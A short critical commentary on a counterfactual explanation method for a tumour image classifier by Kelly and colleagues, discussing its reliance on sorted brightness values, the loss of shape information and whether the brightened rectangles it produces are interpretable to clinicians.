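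The method removes the risk that a generator will add a convincing fake tumour, but adversarial examples show that small changes can still be meaningless. The researchers argue that they can trace every change to evidence the classifier has already used. This is true only of the brightness values, because the method sorts them and discards their arrangement. If the classifier relied on a tumour's outline, that outline is lost, and the rectangle may change the decision for a different reason.

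A clinician is unlikely to mistake such a patch for a tumour, so it gives less false reassurance than a realistic lesion. But it may also be much harder to interpret. A slightly brighter rectangle shows where a small change can alter the decision, but gives little indication of what the classifier treats it as. Kelly and colleagues leave to future work whether clinicians find these images useful for checking a classifier.
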